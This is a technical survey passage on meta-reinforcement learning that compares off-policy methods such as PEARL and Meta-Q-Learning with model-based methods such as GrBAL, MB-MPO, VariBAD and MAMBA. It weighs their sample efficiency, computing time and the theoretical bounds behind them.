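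The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that researchers found off-policy methods harder to extend to meta-RL, so most early meta-RL methods were on-policy. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for the difficulty. First, a meta-learner should practise adapting from the kind of data it will have in a new task. Its current policy will collect that data, but a replay buffer mostly contains data from older policies. Second, value-based methods don't directly control which states the agent visits, so they don't readily learn to explore. When Rakelly and colleagues simply combined off-policy learning with meta-RL, they could not get the result to train.

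### PEARL: inferring the task from recent data

Their solution, PEARL, separates inferring the task from acting in it. An encoder network takes in a set of transitions, called the context, and outputs a probability distribution over a short vector $z$ that describes the task. The policy and the value function receive $z$ as an extra input. Meta-training repeats these steps:

1. For each training task, draw $z$ from a standard normal distribution, act with the policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, and store the transitions in that task's replay buffer.
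2. Give the encoder some of these transitions, draw a new $z$ from its output, and collect more data. Repeat this a set number of times.
3. For each update, draw two separate batches from the task's buffer: a context batch from recent data only, and a training batch from the whole buffer.
4. Encode the context batch and draw $z$.
5. Use SAC to update the policy and value function on the training batch, with this $z$ as input. Update the encoder to reduce the value function's error, with a penalty for moving its output far from the standard normal distribution.

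Only the encoder needs data that resemble the agent's current exploration, so the policy and value function can reuse everything in the buffer. In a new task, the weights stay fixed. The agent first draws $z$ from the standard normal distribution and keeps it for a whole episode. It then adds the episode to the context and draws a new $z$ based on that context.

The encoder turns each transition into a normal distribution with mean $\mu_n$ and variance $\sigma_n^2$, then multiplies these distributions together. For each number in $z$, the result has

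$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_n \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_n \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}$$

One hundred transitions with $\sigma_n = 1$ give $\sigma = 0.1$. The estimate becomes more certain as data accumulate, and their order doesn't matter. But the formula treats every transition as independent evidence, so a hundred nearly identical transitions produce as much certainty as a hundred varied ones with the same $\sigma_n$.

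PEARL uses the same $z$ for the current state and for the next state in the target, so its value function gives no credit for an action that only reveals information about the task. PEARL explores instead through random draws of $z$, a form of posterior sampling that can search the same places repeatedly, as in the grid example from VariBAD.

Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on six running problems with a simulated cheetah, ant, humanoid and walker. They measured returns after two exploratory episodes of 200 steps. PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer meta-training steps than MAML, ProMP and RL², which ran for 100 million steps. Its final return was also 50% to 100% higher on five of the six problems.

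The measure favours PEARL because it ignores rewards during exploration, whereas RL² is trained to earn reward from the first step. The results average only three seeds. Most of the saving in samples probably comes from off-policy training, since PEARL got similar results with a recurrent encoder when the cheetah had to match a target speed, though optimisation was slower. Success on running problems may not carry over to broader task sets. In the original Meta-World results, PEARL did worse than both RL² and MAML on the new skills in ML10 and ML45.

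PEARL also did well when rewards were sparse in the new task. A point agent had to find a goal on a semicircle and received a reward only near it. PEARL began to adapt after about five episodes. It reached a higher return than MAESN, which explores by drawing a random vector for each episode, and used about 1 million meta-training steps, compared with 100 million for MAESN. Both methods received distance-based rewards in meta-training. A version of PEARL with a single fixed estimate of $z$ failed because it could not explore by trying different values of $z$.

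Using a twentieth of the samples would cut the 160 million steps in the earlier example to 8 million and the break-even point to about 4 tasks. But off-policy methods also reduce the samples that ordinary RL needs. If learning from scratch then took 200,000 steps instead of 2 million, the break-even point would be about 40 tasks. Comparing off-policy meta-RL with on-policy learning from scratch therefore exaggerates the advantage of meta-learning.

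### Meta-Q-Learning: reusing old tasks to learn a new one

PEARL stops using its replay buffer after meta-training. *Meta-Q-Learning* (Fakoor, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2019) describes MQL, a method that continues to use the buffer to adapt to new tasks. MQL starts with TD3 and gives the policy and value function the hidden state of a GRU that has processed the history so far. Meta-training simply maximises the average return over all the training tasks.

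Before any further adaptation, this agent performed about as well as PEARL on four running problems. It trains across tasks and uses its memory to respond to each one, so it is a recurrent meta-learner like RL², with an off-policy outer loop, although Fakoor and colleagues present it as a baseline without meta-learning.

MQL then adapts the weights to a new task. It collects 200 steps and updates the policy on them, with a penalty for moving far from the meta-trained weights $\theta_{\text{meta}}$. Next, it looks for useful transitions in the buffer. A simple classifier learns to distinguish transitions in the new task from stored ones, and each stored transition $\tau$ gets the weight

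$$\beta(\tau) = \frac{P(\text{new} \mid \tau)}{P(\text{old} \mid \tau)}$$

A stored transition has a weight of 4 if the classifier assigns it an 80% probability of coming from the new task, and 0.25 if the probability is 20%. MQL limits very large weights so that a few transitions can't dominate. It makes up to 100 times as many updates with the old data as with the new.

The similarity of the new task to the old ones also sets the strength $\lambda$ of the penalty:

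$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\,\frac{\left(\sum_k \beta_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \beta_k^2}$$

where $m$ is the number of transitions. If all the weights are equal, $\lambda$ is 0 and the policy can move freely. If only one transition out of 100 has any weight, $\lambda$ is 0.99 and the policy stays close to its starting point.

Fakoor and colleagues used the same six problems as PEARL, with five seeds. MQL matched or beat the earlier methods on every problem except the ant with a goal position and the walker with changed physics. MAML and ProMP needed about 100 million steps to reach much lower returns. The results for the earlier methods came from Rakelly and colleagues' published code and training logs, so this comparison doesn't independently confirm PEARL's savings.

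The old data improved adaptation in the two problems where Fakoor and colleagues tested its effect separately. Both problems had only two tasks, running forwards and backwards, so the buffer probably already contained experience of the direction being tested. In a more demanding test, where the cheetah was trained on speeds from 0 to 1.5 and tested on speeds from 2.5 to 3, MQL clearly outperformed PEARL, which can't adapt by changing its weights. Fakoor and colleagues also concluded that the training and test tasks in the standard benchmarks were too similar to distinguish good meta-RL methods from simple ones.

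### Off-policy training with a recurrent policy

Rakelly and colleagues had also tried an off-policy recurrent policy, using an older algorithm called DDPG, without reasonable results. The recurrent policy that Ni and colleagues found competitive used TD3 or SAC instead. Its value function takes the whole history $h$ in place of the state:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(h', \pi(h'))$$

The next history $h'$ includes what the agent has just learned, so information gained now can raise the target, which it cannot do in PEARL. The agent can therefore learn to explore now for more reward later, as in RL². AMAGO trains on stored trials in a similar way.

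*Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) directly tested a change to the outer loop by replacing VariBAD's policy gradient with an off-policy algorithm. This made VariBAD much more sample-efficient on a grid, a semicircle and the cheetah speed problem, with no loss of final performance. Ni and colleagues' recurrent policy did better still on two navigation problems. It also learned faster and reached a higher return than the original VariBAD on a problem where the cheetah had to find out which way to run.

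The original VariBAD kept its lead on the ant and humanoid direction problems. On-policy algorithms also did better on these problems when the agent could see the direction, so the weakness seems to lie more in the off-policy algorithms than in the memory. On-policy training is still used. *METTA*, for example, trains its memory and policy with PPO on complete trials.

### When stored data mislead the agent

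Stored data can teach an agent the wrong way to recognise a task. Suppose a goal is either on the left or on the right, and a skilled policy for each task collected the data. All the data from the left-goal task shows movement to the left, so the encoder can identify the task from the actions alone and ignore the rewards. If the agent then explores a new task by moving right, the encoder infers that the goal is on the right, even when the agent finds no reward there.

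*Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this problem context shift. It is most serious in offline meta-RL, where the agent trains on a fixed dataset and can't collect new experience to correct the error. The paper addresses it by training the task representation to contain as little information as possible about the policy that collected the data.

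PEARL reduces the mismatch by collecting new context data every 1,000 updates and drawing the context only from the latest batch. Performance dropped sharply when Rakelly and colleagues drew the context from the whole buffer instead. Using the same batch of old data for both the context and the value update recovered some of the lost performance, possibly because the correlation between the two made learning easier.

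A recurrent policy is less exposed to this problem because each stored action comes with the history that preceded it. But its training data can still contain too few of the histories that its current exploration produces. *Memory Sequence Length of Data Sampling Impacts the Adaptation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared PEARL with VariBAD and found VariBAD more robust to changes in data sampling when rewards were sparse. Good results on stored context can hide the mismatch, so anyone who trains an off-policy meta-learner should test it with data it has collected itself.

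MetaSTAR, an offline agent introduced in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reached high returns within its first episode on tasks outside the training distribution. It combines conservative value estimates with training in a learned world model.

### When computing time is the better measure

A step on a real robot takes time and may cause damage. At 20 steps per second, 1 million steps take about 14 hours and 100 million take 58 days, so needing 100 times fewer steps can make an experiment possible. In simulation, 160 million steps take 44 hours at 1,000 steps per second but only 27 minutes at 100,000. Since 2021, simulators such as Brax and Isaac Gym have reached hundreds of thousands of steps per second for simple robots by running thousands of copies of an environment in parallel on a GPU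 or similar chip.

At such speeds, most of the training time goes into updating the network. Off-policy methods save steps by making more updates per step, so they can finish later than a method that uses far more data. Ni and colleagues measured the time their recurrent agent took for 1 million steps:

| Problem | Recurrent agent | Specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Goal on a semicircle | 12 hours | 2.3 hours (off-policy VariBAD) |
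| Cheetah with changed physics | 7 hours | 0.4 hours (MRPO) |
| Hopper that observes only velocities | 22.5 hours | 102 hours (VRM) |

On the cheetah, they describe their agent as over 80% more sample-efficient than MRPO, an on-policy method without memory. Even if this means the agent needed only a fifth of MRPO's steps, MRPO would have finished in less than a third of the agent's time.

The semicircle result shows why it helps to measure elapsed time and total computation separately. Eight runs of the recurrent agent can share a GPU, while off-policy VariBAD needs one to itself. If eight simultaneous runs each take 12 hours, the recurrent agent averages 1.5 GPU-hours per run, compared with 2.3 for VariBAD. A researcher who needs many seeds would therefore use less GPU time with the recurrent agent, but would get a single result sooner with VariBAD.

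Based on the semicircle timing, a method that needs 100 times as many steps as the recurrent agent would still finish first if it could process more than about 2,300 steps per second, including its network updates. Ni and colleagues argue that sample efficiency often matters more than computing time, which is a sound priority for real robots and slow simulators. But when the simulator takes up only a small part of the training time, reducing the number of steps saves little time, and the hours needed to reach a given return are a more useful measure.

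## Learning a model of the environment to save samples

In published comparisons, agents that plan or practise with a learned model have needed about 3 to 100 times fewer environment steps than model-free agents. But most of the model-free agents used on-policy methods, which discard old data, so the comparisons overstate the model's contribution. On some problems, the model-free agents also reached higher final returns.

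### Why prediction needs less data

In the circle task, a policy-gradient update learns nothing from an episode that misses the goal. A dynamics model can still learn from that episode, because it is trained to predict the next state, which is observed at every step. An episode of 200 steps therefore provides 200 training examples, each with a whole state as its target instead of a single reward.

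Old data stay useful for learning a model, as they do in off-policy value learning, because the outcome of an action does not depend on which policy chose it. The agent can also use the model to simulate experience and try new behaviour without taking any real steps.

In meta-RL, the model also has to account for the task. If the goal is on the left in half the tasks and on the right in the other half, a model that doesn't use the agent's history will predict half the reward on each side, which is wrong in every task. So the model needs a memory or some other way to adapt to each task.

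### What a model costs

An agent that plans with a learned model tends to choose plans whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose the agent compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each return has an independent random error of about 10 points. The plan with the highest estimate will look about 32 points better than it is. A policy trained inside the model can exploit the model's errors in the same way. Errors also build up over a long simulation, because each prediction becomes the input to the next.

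An accurate model doesn't guarantee good planning. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chain of states where one of ten actions leads forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. An agent with a perfect model that tries 1,000 random action sequences has a 63% chance of finding one that stays on the chain for three steps. The chance falls to one in ten million for ten steps.

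Chang and colleagues also added planning to MR.Q, a method for learning single tasks that normally learns a model only to get a useful representation of the state. Its average score on five simulated robots fell from 1.46 to 0.67, although its model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, a method that generally benefits from planning. The planner used the model for three steps and a value estimate for everything after that. The value estimate was trained for the learned policy's actions and was often too high for the different actions that planning selected. Using the lowest of ten value estimates largely solved the problem and raised the score to 1.54.

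A model can also be harder to learn than a good policy. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization* (Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of pouring water into a cup, which takes a fairly simple policy but has very complex dynamics. On such problems, a model-based agent may learn quickly at first but level off at a lower performance than a model-free one.

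### Adapting the model instead of the policy

Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, applied both kinds of meta-learning to a dynamics model. Their gradient-based learner, GrBAL, adapts the model's weights as MAML adapts a policy's. Their recurrent learner, ReBAL, adapts through a hidden state, like RL². Both allow for a new task at any moment, since a robot can lose a leg or reach new ground in the middle of an episode. At each time step, GrBAL does the following:

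1. Take the last $M$ transitions, 32 for a simulated cheetah or 16 for an ant.
2. Starting from the meta-trained weights $\theta$, take one gradient step that makes these transitions more probable under the model:
$$\phi_t = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=t-M}^{t-1} \log p_\theta(s_{m+1}\mid s_m,a_m)$$
3. Simulate many action sequences with the adapted model and score them with the reward function, which the agent already knows.
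4. Carry out the first action of the chosen plan, discard $\phi_t$, and repeat.

Meta-training adjusts $\theta$ so that the adapted model predicts the next $K$ steps well. The loss is a prediction error on stored data, so ordinary differentiation gives the meta-gradient, without the sampling corrections that MAML needs in RL.

GrBAL can adapt from 16 or 32 transitions without any reward, while MAML used at least 4,000 time steps per update on its robot problems. But GrBAL's planning takes a lot of computation. For the cheetah, it compared 2,500 sequences of 15 steps at test time, which requires 37,500 predictions per action. GrBAL also can't search for an invisible goal, because it must be given the reward function in advance.

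In simulation, the cheetah had to run with a disabled joint, on slopes, or over floating blocks, and the ant had to run with a crippled leg. The model-free baselines were MAML and a TRPO policy trained across all the environments. Nagabandi and colleagues trained both until performance stopped improving, which took the equivalent of about two days of real experience. GrBAL and ReBAL used the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours. They came close to MAML's final return on the cheetah with a disabled joint but stayed below it on the ant.

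Nagabandi and colleagues describe this as 1,000 times less data, but two days is only 16 to 32 times as long as 1.5 to 3 hours. The saving is large either way, but its exact size is unclear.

They also compared the methods with the same small amount of training data. TRPO did poorly, and GrBAL was generally better than ReBAL. When the environment changed quickly, updating an ordinary model with gradient steps, without meta-training, was worse than leaving it unchanged. The advantage therefore came from training the model to adapt rather than from adaptation alone.

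For the real-robot test, Nagabandi and colleagues used a small six-legged robot whose state consisted of 24 measurements. They collected about 30 minutes of random movement on each of carpet, styrofoam and turf, or about 54,000 steps in total at ten commands per second. MAML's training on simulated robots used up to 160 million steps, which would take about six months at the same rate.

On the three training surfaces, GrBAL followed the intended path about as well as a model that did not adapt. It was better in five of the twelve tests, worse in six and equal in one. It did clearly better in conditions absent from training: a missing leg, a slope, a load to pull, or errors in the robot's estimate of its own orientation. The robot experiments show that the method is practical, but they included only model-based baselines, so they do not measure a saving in samples over RL² or MAML.

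The lower final return on the ant may be a more general weakness. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) reports that PPO and SAC outperformed GrBAL and ReBAL on comparable tasks and links this to the lower final performance of model-based methods.

### MB-MPO: running MAML across learned models

Clavera and colleagues used meta-learning to make a policy less vulnerable to model errors. Their method, MB-MPO, learns five models of a single environment and treats each model as a separate task for MAML:

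1. Collect 4,000 real steps, using policies adapted to the different models. (The first batch uses random actions.)
2. Train the five models on the real data collected so far, each on a different random subset.
3. In each model, simulate episodes with the starting policy, take one policy-gradient step, and simulate more episodes with the adapted policy.
4. Update the starting weights as in MAML. Repeat steps 3 and 4, normally 30 times, before collecting more real data.

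Policy optimisation uses 100,000 simulated steps for the 4,000 real ones. The starting policy can learn behaviour that works in all of the models where they agree, and it learns to change easily in response to a gradient step where they disagree.

The adapted policies also improve data collection. Each tends to exploit the errors of its own model, so running the policy in the real environment produces data where that model is wrong. Collecting data with the adapted policies instead of the starting policy raised performance by 12% on the cheetah and 11% on a walker.

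Clavera and colleagues tested how well MB-MPO tolerates model errors by adding noise and a systematic bias to the models' predictions. With a strong bias, an earlier method that trained one policy across several models failed completely, while MB-MPO still learned to run forwards. In episodes of 1,000 steps, removing the inner update made training unstable, and in some runs the policy lost good behaviour it had already learned.

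On benchmarks with five moving robots and a robot arm, MB-MPO matched the final performance of four model-free algorithms (DDPG, TRPO, PPO and ACKTR) with 10 to 100 times less data. It needed the equivalent of 30 to 90 minutes of real experience. On the cheetah, it used 70 times fewer samples than TRPO but took 7 hours of computing time, compared with 5.5 for TRPO.

MB-MPO learns one environment from scratch, and its comparison included neither RL² nor MAML trained on a range of real tasks, so these figures do not show that a model reduces the number of samples meta-training needs. If anything, MB-MPO weakens the case for meta-training, because it reduces the number of samples needed to learn from scratch. DDPG was also the only off-policy baseline, and the comparison did not include SAC or DDPG's successor, TD3.

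### VariBAD: predicting without planning

VariBAD lies on the boundary between the two approaches. A recurrent encoder turns the history into a probability distribution over a short task vector $m$, and a second network, the decoder, uses $m$ to predict the trial's states and rewards. The policy receives the current state and the distribution over $m$. If $\tau_{:t}$ is the history up to time $t$ and $\tau$ is the whole trial, the encoder and decoder are trained to maximise

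$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m\mid\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau\mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m\mid\tau_{:t})\,\|\,q(m\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big)$$

The first term favours task vectors that predict the trial well, including the part the agent hasn't yet seen. The second discourages large changes in the belief from one step to the next.

VariBAD trains its policy on real data with a model-free algorithm. It never uses the decoder's predictions to plan or to generate experience, and it does not use the decoder at test time. On the simulated robots, Zintgraf and colleagues trained the decoder to predict only rewards, because this worked better even for a walker whose physics changed. VariBAD therefore had no dynamics model to plan with in those experiments.

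Without the decoder and its training objective, VariBAD is essentially RL², so comparing them shows what learning to predict adds. Both adapted within the first episode on the simulated robots, but RL² got less reward when the cheetah had to find its direction, and it learned more slowly and less stably. On the small grid, both came close to Bayes-optimal behaviour, but RL² got worse after four episodes, the length of its training trials, while VariBAD remained stable. Prediction therefore seems to help the memory represent the task, but it does not by itself reduce the number of samples needed as model-based RL usually does, because the original VariBAD still trained its policy on-policy.

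### MAMBA: practising inside a world model

*MAMBA* (Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2024) combined this kind of memory with simulated experience. The method is unrelated to the Mamba network used for algorithm distillation. It builds on DreamerV3, a single-task method whose recurrent world model predicts the next observation and reward. DreamerV3 trains its policy on short simulated continuations of real histories, so it doesn't need to plan when it acts.

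A world model that receives the whole history can learn to predict outcomes under the agent's current uncertainty about the task. Its best prediction of the next reward is the average over the tasks still possible, which is the reward $R^+$ of the Bayes-adaptive MDP. An agent can therefore practise exploring as well as moving in the model.

MAMBA makes three changes to Dreamer. It adds the reward and the time step to the observations. It feeds each trial to the world model from the beginning, whereas Dreamer uses random segments of 64 steps. In a trial of 900 steps, a segment that starts at step 400 would leave out a goal the agent found at step 100. Finally, MAMBA first trains on the early part of each trial and gradually works up to the whole trial, because an untrained model predicts long sequences poorly.

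Rimon and colleagues used four seeds to compare it with RL², VariBAD and HyperX, an extension of VariBAD. In the room problems, the agent had to find a goal in each room in turn and remember all the goals for the next episode. The robot arm had to reach hidden goals in a fixed order. The table gives the average return over a trial and the approximate number of steps before each method stopped improving.

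| Problem | RL² | VariBAD | MAMBA | Model-free steps | MAMBA's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal on a semicircle | 239.4 | 218.0 | 242.2 | 10 million | 2 million |
| Hidden exit from a room | 79.9 | 70.7 | 73.9 | 20 million | 4 million |
| Three rooms | 108.0 | 158.7 | 156.2 | 100 million | 6 million |
| Six rooms | 64.9 | −11.0 | 94.5 | 100 million | 6 million |
| Arm, one goal | 595.8 | 473.7 | 655.5 | 150 million | 10 million |
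| Arm, two goals | 404.0 | 46.6 | 285.8 | 150 million | 10 million |
| Arm, three goals | 390.6 | 0.2 | 325.0 | 150 million | 10 million |
| Arm, four goals | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 150 million | 10 million |

The step count for the arm is for VariBAD, and Rimon and colleagues don't give one for RL². They write that MAMBA beat RL² on every problem except the hidden exit, but by their figures, RL² also did better on the arm with two and three goals. VariBAD and MAMBA performed about equally with three rooms. When a simulated humanoid had to find the right direction, MAMBA reached a return of 2,406 in 30 million steps, compared with 1,369 for VariBAD in 100 million.

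Much of the saving in steps comes from Dreamer. Without MAMBA's changes, Dreamer scored 241.1 on the semicircle task, also in 2 million steps. The changes mattered more when the agent had to remember several goals. On the arm task with one goal, Dreamer and MAMBA did about equally well in the first episode, but MAMBA did better in the next two.

The room problems also show a weakness in VariBAD's training, which has it predict the whole trial at once, while Dreamer predicts one step ahead. When Rimon and colleagues limited VariBAD's predictions to ten nearby transitions, its return in five rooms rose from 0.9 to 15.1, still far below MAMBA's 113.1. They argue that local prediction suits tasks made of independent parts, because the agent can learn about each part separately without needing examples of every combination.

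MAMBA's memory makes it slower to train than Dreamer, since the world model has to process every trial from the start. In Rimon and colleagues' timing test, it still trained about as fast as the model-free methods or faster. It also needed less tuning. Three published settings for VariBAD gave returns of 473.7, 104.6 and 20.4 on the arm with one goal, while MAMBA used nearly the same settings throughout.

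### World models across tasks and generated adaptation data

More recently, *MrCoM* (2025) trains a single world model for several scenarios and reports strong generalisation. One part of its objective extracts the information that matters in each scenario, and another aligns the model's training with what the policy needs. This alignment addresses a common problem where a model can have a low average error but still be wrong in the few states that determine the return.

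MetaSTAR, the offline agent in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, gives its world model a segment of real data from one task before generating simulated steps, which keeps the simulated experience consistent with that task. MetaSTAR then trains its value estimate on both real and simulated transitions, and keeps the estimate conservative because the model is unreliable for actions missing from the dataset.

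A model can also supply data for adapting to a new task. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Ada and Ugur, 2024) adds such a model to NoRML, a variant of MAML for tasks that differ in their dynamics. NoRML adapts without rewards, using a learned substitute for the advantage. The hybrid method, UMCNP, trains its model on transitions stored during meta-training, so it needs no extra meta-training steps. In a new task, UMCNP collects one real episode, encodes each transition, and averages the encodings into a description of the dynamics. The model then generates 24 more episodes for the policy-gradient update.

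Ada and Ugur compared the hybrid with NoRML on a point agent pushed by an unknown force:

| Data for adaptation | Return afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 real episode | −11.49 |
| 1 real and 24 generated episodes | −1.02 |
| 25 real episodes | −1.20 |

On a pole-balancing problem with a faulty angle sensor, UMCNP scored 424 after only five real transitions, while NoRML scored 145. The benefit was less clear on a walker with unknown physical properties. UMCNP scored 1,845 there, while NoRML scored 1,609 with one real episode and 1,755 with 25, but the uncertainty was more than 300 points either way. UMCNP reduces the experience needed in each new task, but not the larger amount needed for meta-training.

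### What the theory says

Theory gives model-based methods an advantage in one simplified setting. There is a single task with $S$ states and $A$ actions, few enough to list in a table, and the agent can ask a simulator for a random next state from any state and action. The number of samples needed to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value then scales, apart from logarithmic factors, as

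$$N_{\text{best}} \sim \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{Q-learning}} \sim \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

The first rate is the best that any method can guarantee, and an agent can achieve it by estimating transition probabilities from counts and then planning with them. The second is the worst-case rate for plain Q-learning, a model-free method that updates a table of action values from one sampled transition at a time. The rates differ by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

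Q-learning can close this gap without learning a model. Martin Wainwright showed in 2019 that a variance-reduced version reaches the best rate, apart from logarithmic factors. It periodically uses a large batch of samples to calculate an accurate target for its current value table, then uses further samples to learn only the remaining corrections. The plain algorithm's extra factor therefore comes from noise that model-free methods can reduce.

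Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, report that model-based methods can also achieve optimal sample use when the agent has to explore for itself or learn from a fixed dataset. It is still unknown whether model-free methods can do so in every case while keeping their lower memory use. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, represent the transition probabilities for $S$ states and $A$ actions as a matrix with $SA$ rows and $S$ columns. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the matrix has 10 million entries, while a table of action values has 10,000.

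These results do not settle the question for deep meta-RL. An agent in an unknown task has to respond to its whole history, so a table would need an entry for every possible history. Even in a two-armed bandit where each pull either gives a reward or doesn't, there are four combinations of arm and result per pull, and more than a trillion possible histories after 20 pulls. Neural networks have to generalise between histories, and the bounds for tables do not describe how well they do this. RL² and MAML also normally use policy gradients, so the rate for plain Q-learning doesn't apply to them.

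### When each approach has needed fewer samples

The evidence for model-based methods is strongest when the dynamics change, the next few states reveal the change, and the agent already knows the reward function. Under these conditions, GrBAL and ReBAL came close to MAML's final return on the cheetah with a disabled joint. On the ant, they used fewer samples than MAML but never reached its final return.

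On several problems where rewards are sparse and the agent has to remember what it found, learning a world model has taken fewer samples than on-policy training. The fairest comparison is the semicircle task, where MAMBA reached about the same return as RL² in a fifth of the steps. On the arm task with two or three goals, RL² reached a higher final return, so it is the better choice when the step budget is large enough.

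The advantage of a learned model over off-policy model-free methods is much less certain, because PEARL, one such method, achieved a reduction in samples over on-policy methods similar to those reported for learned models. None of the experiments with GrBAL, MB-MPO or MAMBA included an off-policy recurrent policy, which would be the best control for separating the benefit of the model from the benefit of reusing old data.

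Single-task results show how much the benefit of learning a model can depend on the problem. Chang and colleagues gave every method 1 million steps. MR.Q and SimbaV2 are model-free. TD-MPC2 and MRS.Q, a version of MR.Q with ten value estimates, plan with a learned model.

| Average score | Gym robots | DeepMind Control Suite | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
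| SimbaV2 | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Scores are comparable only within a column. Planning helped most on the humanoid with hands, the most complex robot. On the Control Suite, the model-free methods did slightly better with the same number of samples and without the extra computation of planning at every step.
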